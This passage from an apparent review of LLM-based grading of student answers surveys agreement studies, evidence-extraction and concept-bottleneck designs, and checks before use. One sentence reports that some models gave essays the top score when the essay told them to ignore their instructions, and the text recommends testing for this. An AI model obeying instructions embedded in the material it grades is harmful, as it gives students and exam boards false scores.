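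GPT-5's mathematics result is impressive but probably overstates how well it grades. The exams included multiple-choice questions, which need no interpretation, and the published result covers only 273 of the 332 mathematics answers. The science result covers an even smaller share, 158 of 262. Several of the researchers work for Colleague AI, an education company.

A much larger test used British exam questions. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 answers to mock versions of the GCSE, an exam taken at about 16, each marked independently by two examiners. The best model for each subject agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other:

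| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The models did this at their lowest reasoning settings, which meant no reasoning for all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, and small models did about as well as large ones. The science answers are probably the closest large-scale match to the condensation question. The leads are slightly exaggerated because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results. The English result is based on only eight questions. All three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that ran the mock exams.

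Agreement is weaker on other tasks. In Jin and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max had average QWKs of 0.430 and 0.446 on the ASAP essays when prompted, and both graded too harshly. Asking each model why the essay didn't deserve the next score down raised the averages to 0.471 and 0.506. Because this question is about the essay's strengths, the improvement suggests that the models had detected merits that their original scores didn't reflect, though the question may simply have made them grade more leniently.

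Hardy's concern is inference and justification, where the evidence has changed over time. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o and three other models from its period agreed with people more on factual criteria than on those that required inference. Its own experiment used openly available models, not the leading commercial ones, to score 631 German answers in economics and medicine for how well students reasoned with evidence from online sources. For 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a model maintained or raised agreement among the raters. But the researchers used the best of 523 combinations of prompt and settings for each criterion, and a school that had to choose one in advance would do worse.

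GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have had extensive post-training, yet Corsi and colleagues found that their marks for psychology assignments followed linguistic features more closely than human marks did. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made more errors than a small fine-tuned encoder when marking partly correct biology answers. These results don't show why a model gave a particular score.

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed closely with human graders in four areas of mathematics. The researchers checked the largest disagreements and found that in several, the model was right and the human record contained a clerical error.

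There seem to be no published figures yet for how accurately GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable models score student answers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra for a different task, judging research submissions written by AI agents. It gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade in all four of its attempts, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra was consistent partly because it never let a submission past the second of three requirements.

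## Scoring systems built around evidence

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can recognise a relevant argument but not use that information when it grades. If so, developers can design the scoring system to require its use. Such a system finds the passage relevant to each rubric element, judges whether the passage meets that element, and combines the judgements into a score.

### The condensation answers, step by step

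The condensation rubric has two elements, the source of the water and the explanation of why it formed drops. A system that worked perfectly would produce this record:

| Element | Misspelled answer | Met? | Fluent answer | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "alredy in the air as vaper" | Yes | "originate from the iced water inside the glass" | No |
| Explanation | "the glas is cold so it turnd bak in to likwid" | Yes | "moisture gradually passes through the surface" | No |

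A fixed rule then adds the judgements, with $e$ equal to 1 for an element the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = e_{\text{source}} + e_{\text{explanation}}$$

The misspelled answer gets 2 and the fluent one gets 0. The rule uses only two numbers, so spelling and tone can affect the score only by changing a judgement.

A rule can also enforce conditions that a model might apply loosely. For the question about Rose, the score is $t(1+d)$, where $t$ is 1 for a correct trait, $d$ is 1 for a supporting detail, and each is otherwise 0. An answer with the wrong trait therefore scores 0 even if it includes a supporting detail.

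Surface bias can still affect the score before the rule applies. The model might misread "vaper" and conclude that the answer gives no source for the water, or accept "moisture gradually passes through the surface" because it sounds scientific. Suppose the system recognises a correct element 98% of the time in well-spelled answers but only 90% of the time in badly spelled ones. If its errors on the two elements are independent, complete answers will get full marks 96% of the time when well spelled and 81% of the time when badly spelled.

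This lets a teacher see where the mistake happened. For the misspelled answer, "Source: no passage found" shows the problem, which a score of 1 alone would not. If the model has to copy passages exactly, software can also check that the words appear in the student's answer. That would catch the error Deng and colleagues observed, in which a grader credited a student with an explanation from the reference answer.

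### Extracting evidence before scoring

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits grading between two prompts. A language model fills in a record of the evidence for each part of the rubric in response to the first prompt, then gives a score in response to the second.

One of their examples is a question about which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. The rubric in effect gives one point for a valid conclusion and one for each of up to two improvements. A student concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The system recorded the conclusion and the suggestion about weight, left out the one about the type of plastic, and gave the answer 2 points. Whether the missing suggestion deserved a point is debatable, but a teacher can see from the record exactly what to check.

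AutoSCORE has the model decide this score, although a fixed rule could have calculated it. The second prompt includes the student's original answer as well as the record, so the model can correct mistakes in the record. With the answer in the prompt, its spelling and tone can still affect the score directly.

The researchers compared AutoSCORE with a single prompt on three ASAP-SAS questions and one set of ASAP essays. The table gives QWK before and after they added the extraction step:

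| Task | Parts in the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3 | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| Biology | 1 | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| Reading | 4 | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
| Essays | 5 | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

QWK rose in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six on reading and essays, where the rubrics have the most parts. The reading gains are encouraging because Hardy found models weakest on reading questions, but the best reading result is still below the common pass mark of 0.70. Both Llama models got worse on the biology question, which mostly requires counting correct items. The researchers suggest that extraction mistakes may have outweighed the benefit of the extra step.

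Trained annotators checked about a fifth of the science and biology records. In 90% of science answers, the system correctly judged whether there was a valid conclusion, but it correctly counted the improvements to the experiment's design in only 72%. The published figures don't separate clumsily written answers from well-written ones, so they can't show whether the system makes these mistakes more often with weak writers.

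AutoSCORE also takes longer per answer, and someone has to design the record for each rubric by hand. None of the three models was trained to reason at length before answering, so the gains may be smaller for newer models that already work through a rubric before scoring.

The passage a model extracts as evidence doesn't always justify its score. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini score eight qualities of middle-school writing and extract the evidence for each. When a response had no conclusion, human markers typically highlighted nothing, while the model highlighted all of the text, even when both had given a score of 0.

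The model also rarely reported that something was missing. Of the responses that markers scored 0 for their conclusion, it gave a 0 to only 14%. Its QWK with the markers ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 across the eight qualities, compared with 0.38 to 0.68 between the markers themselves. The markers couldn't see the writing task beside each response, which probably made their scores less reliable. Still, an extractor that rarely reports missing evidence is particularly risky for the fluent condensation answer, which contains a plausible phrase for each element.

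### Concept bottlenecks

A statistical model, rather than a rule, can combine the judgements. In *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features*, Bruno and Becker (2025) explored using a language model to measure features of an essay and a simpler model to turn them into a score. Walsh and Ivan's system for situational judgment tests has a similar structure.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, used a concept bottleneck, which prevents the score from depending on anything except a set of named judgements. In the first stage, a language model reads the answer and estimates a level for each of seven or eight concepts, such as factual correctness and coverage of key ideas. In the second, a small formula turns the estimates into a grade:

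$$\hat{c} = \phi(\text{answer}) \qquad \hat{y} = \psi(\hat{c})$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the list of concept estimates and $\hat{y}$ is the grade. The researchers trained $\phi$ on labels for each concept and then froze it before training $\psi$ on human grades. Otherwise, training on the grades could have changed what the concepts meant.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the bottleneck for three of the five models they tested. The figures are macro-F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

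| Model | Computer science answers | Essays | Reading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.529 → 0.580 | 0.485 → 0.466 | 0.463 → 0.486 |
| RoBERTa | 0.563 → 0.570 | 0.526 → 0.545 | 0.514 → 0.530 |
| GPT-2 | 0.416 → 0.615 | 0.488 → 0.507 | 0.419 → 0.486 |

Across all five models, the bottleneck did better in 12 of 15 comparisons, so making the grade traceable usually didn't make it less accurate. The main drawback is that every training answer needs a label for each concept. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted these labels, and three experts then reviewed them.

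They also tested whether changing the concept estimates would change the grade. On the computer science answers, replacing four of the eight estimates with wrong ones cut accuracy from 70% to 27.5%, while correcting estimates raised it to 75%. The grade therefore depends on the estimates, whereas it may not depend on the reasons given in a written explanation. But the test doesn't show that the estimate of factual correctness came from the facts in the answer, so a model could still overestimate the correctness of a well-written wrong answer.

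Surface form can also enter through the list of concepts. Even for short computer science answers, one of the eight concepts is "Fluency / Readability". The second stage learns its weights from human grades, so fluency can earn marks if the graders favoured neat writing. This is easy to see, though, and a developer who thinks fluency is irrelevant can remove the concept and retrain the second stage.

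Fluency can also affect the grade in a way that is harder to spot. Before calculating the grade, the system adjusts each concept estimate using the others to reduce random error. For example, the adjusted estimate for correctness might be 0.8 times the original plus 0.1 times the estimate for fluency. A penalty during training discourages such links, but any that remain between fluency and correctness would work like a halo effect.

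### Testing Hardy's recommendations

Hardy advises researchers to put less effort into prompt engineering and more into six other things:

- training models, question by question, to agree with human-checked scores that follow the rubric
- encoders, or other models that explicitly extract evidence
- scores that come with a calibrated measure of confidence
- statistical comparisons across many questions
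- new datasets from current curricula
- interpretable, interchangeable scoring methods, for which Hardy cites Kim and colleagues

The case for training on scored answers is strong. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024), the Ormerod and Kwako study in Hardy's meta-analysis, reports that fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's average QWK on ASAP-SAS from 0.425 to 0.753. AutoSCORE's extraction step raised the QWK of a closely related model by at most 0.11. But a fine-tuned grader can also agree closely with raters by copying their preferences for length or neatness. Training on separate labels for each rubric element, as Zhao and colleagues did, reduces this risk if the labels are sound.

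Hardy seems too harsh on prompting. AutoSCORE uses only prompts, and it improved most results on the harder rubrics. A good rubric in the prompt also helps a lot, at least with a capable model. In the German dataset from Sun and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's macro-F1 on new questions was 43.3 out of 100 when the prompt only named the score levels and 64.0 when it described what each level required.

The recommendation to use encoders has weaker support. Sun and colleagues' dataset also includes scores for whether students use the relevant scientific concepts correctly, which is close to what the condensation rubric measures. On new questions, the best fine-tuned encoder scored 53.7 on this task and the best fine-tuned decoder scored 60.0. For reasoning skills, the corresponding scores were 60.6 and 65.4. As in their other comparisons, the decoders were much larger.

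Zhao and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa of similar size, each with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2, the only decoder of the three, did worst on both sets of short answers, as Hardy would predict. With the bottleneck, it had the highest macro-F1 of any model on the computer science answers. On the reading answers, it matched BERT but trailed RoBERTa. For each concept, the bottleneck draws on every token in the answer and gives more weight to the relevant ones, so GPT-2's weakness may have come partly from how ordinary fine-tuning extracts a grade from it. The models' training data also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the next-token objective.

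Explicitly extracting evidence therefore has better support than choosing an encoder. So does another of Hardy's suggestions, having a model choose among fixed score levels instead of generating text. Adding a scoring head, which makes a model choose this way, greatly improved the small Llama models' performance on ASAP-SAS.

Reporting a model's confidence in each score would help schools decide which answers a person should check, but Williamson warns that such measures don't necessarily reflect real accuracy. A developer can test them against human scores. Of the scores a model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should match the human scores. Agreement between repeated runs can't replace this test, because the models in Frohn's experiment usually repeated their mistakes.

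### What to check before using a grader

Ofqual, England's regulator, doesn't let AI alone decide a student's mark in a regulated qualification. Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes exams. An exam board would need evidence for its own qualification, students and types of question. It would also need stronger evidence when the stakes are higher or the AI has more influence on the result, so a system that only flags doubtful human marks needs less evidence than one that gives the first mark. Williamson considers this kind of quality checking a promising use.

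The evidence needed also depends on how the system works. For an engine with designed features, Casabianca and colleagues recommend that experts review each feature and its weight. A prompted model has no designed features to review, so they ask for other evidence, including a record of how the developers chose the prompt and an expert review of scores and reasons at every score level. They also recommend rescoring the same answers over time, because a company can change or withdraw its model. When a system uses a fixed rule for the last step of grading, reviewers can again inspect that step, but developers still have to test the judgements the rule uses.

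Casabianca and colleagues tried part of this process with GPT-4 on essays from three tests. GPT-4's QWK with human raters was 0.76 on the GRE, 0.67 on Praxis, a test for prospective teachers, and 0.55 on TOEFL. E-rater's was higher, at 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60, but part of that agreement may come from its reliance on length. They also found that some language models, but not others, awarded the highest score when an essay included text telling them to ignore their instructions and do so. Developers should include such essays in their tests.

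Hardy recommends reporting results separately for questions that depend on meaning. A grader with a QWK of 0.80 on science and 0.60 on reading averages 0.70, which would hide its failure on reading. Developers of an evidence-based system should also report how accurately it judges each rubric element, since high accuracy on an easy element can hide errors on a hard one.

Overall agreement can hide unfairness to particular students too. Casabianca and colleagues recommend comparing QWK between groups and calculating the standardised mean difference for each:

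$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean model score} - \text{mean human score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

If human raters give English learners an average of 1.2 on the condensation question, the model gives them 1.0, and the standard deviation is 0.8, the standardized difference is −0.25. The model therefore scores these students a quarter of a standard deviation lower than human raters do, even if its average for the whole class is right. These estimates are unreliable for small groups, so developers may need to collect extra answers from them.

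Information about a student can also affect a score directly. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the description of the student from "White" to "Black", and the score fell from 1 to 0. ChatGPT's scores can vary between identical requests, so one pair doesn't establish a consistent bias. Developers can repeat the comparison many times to check for one, and can keep such descriptions out of the prompt.

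A further check is whether the model rewards length more than people do. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, sets out a simple method. For each answer $i$, subtract the average human score $h_i$ from the model's score $m_i$, then fit a line that predicts the difference from the answer's length $L_i$:

$$m_i - h_i = \alpha + \beta L_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If $\beta$ is above zero, the model gives longer answers more credit than the human raters did. Kishore demonstrated the method on simulated scores with a built-in length bias, which the usual measures of agreement and consistency missed.

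If a model avoids extreme scores, $\beta$ can be zero or negative even when the model favours length, because the best answers are often the longest. Comparing only answers that received the same human score reduces this problem. The method also can't detect a preference for length that the model shares with the human raters, so developers need padding tests like Walsh and Ivan's to find it.

With perplexity in place of length, and with answers matched for length and human score, the same calculation would test for likelihood bias.
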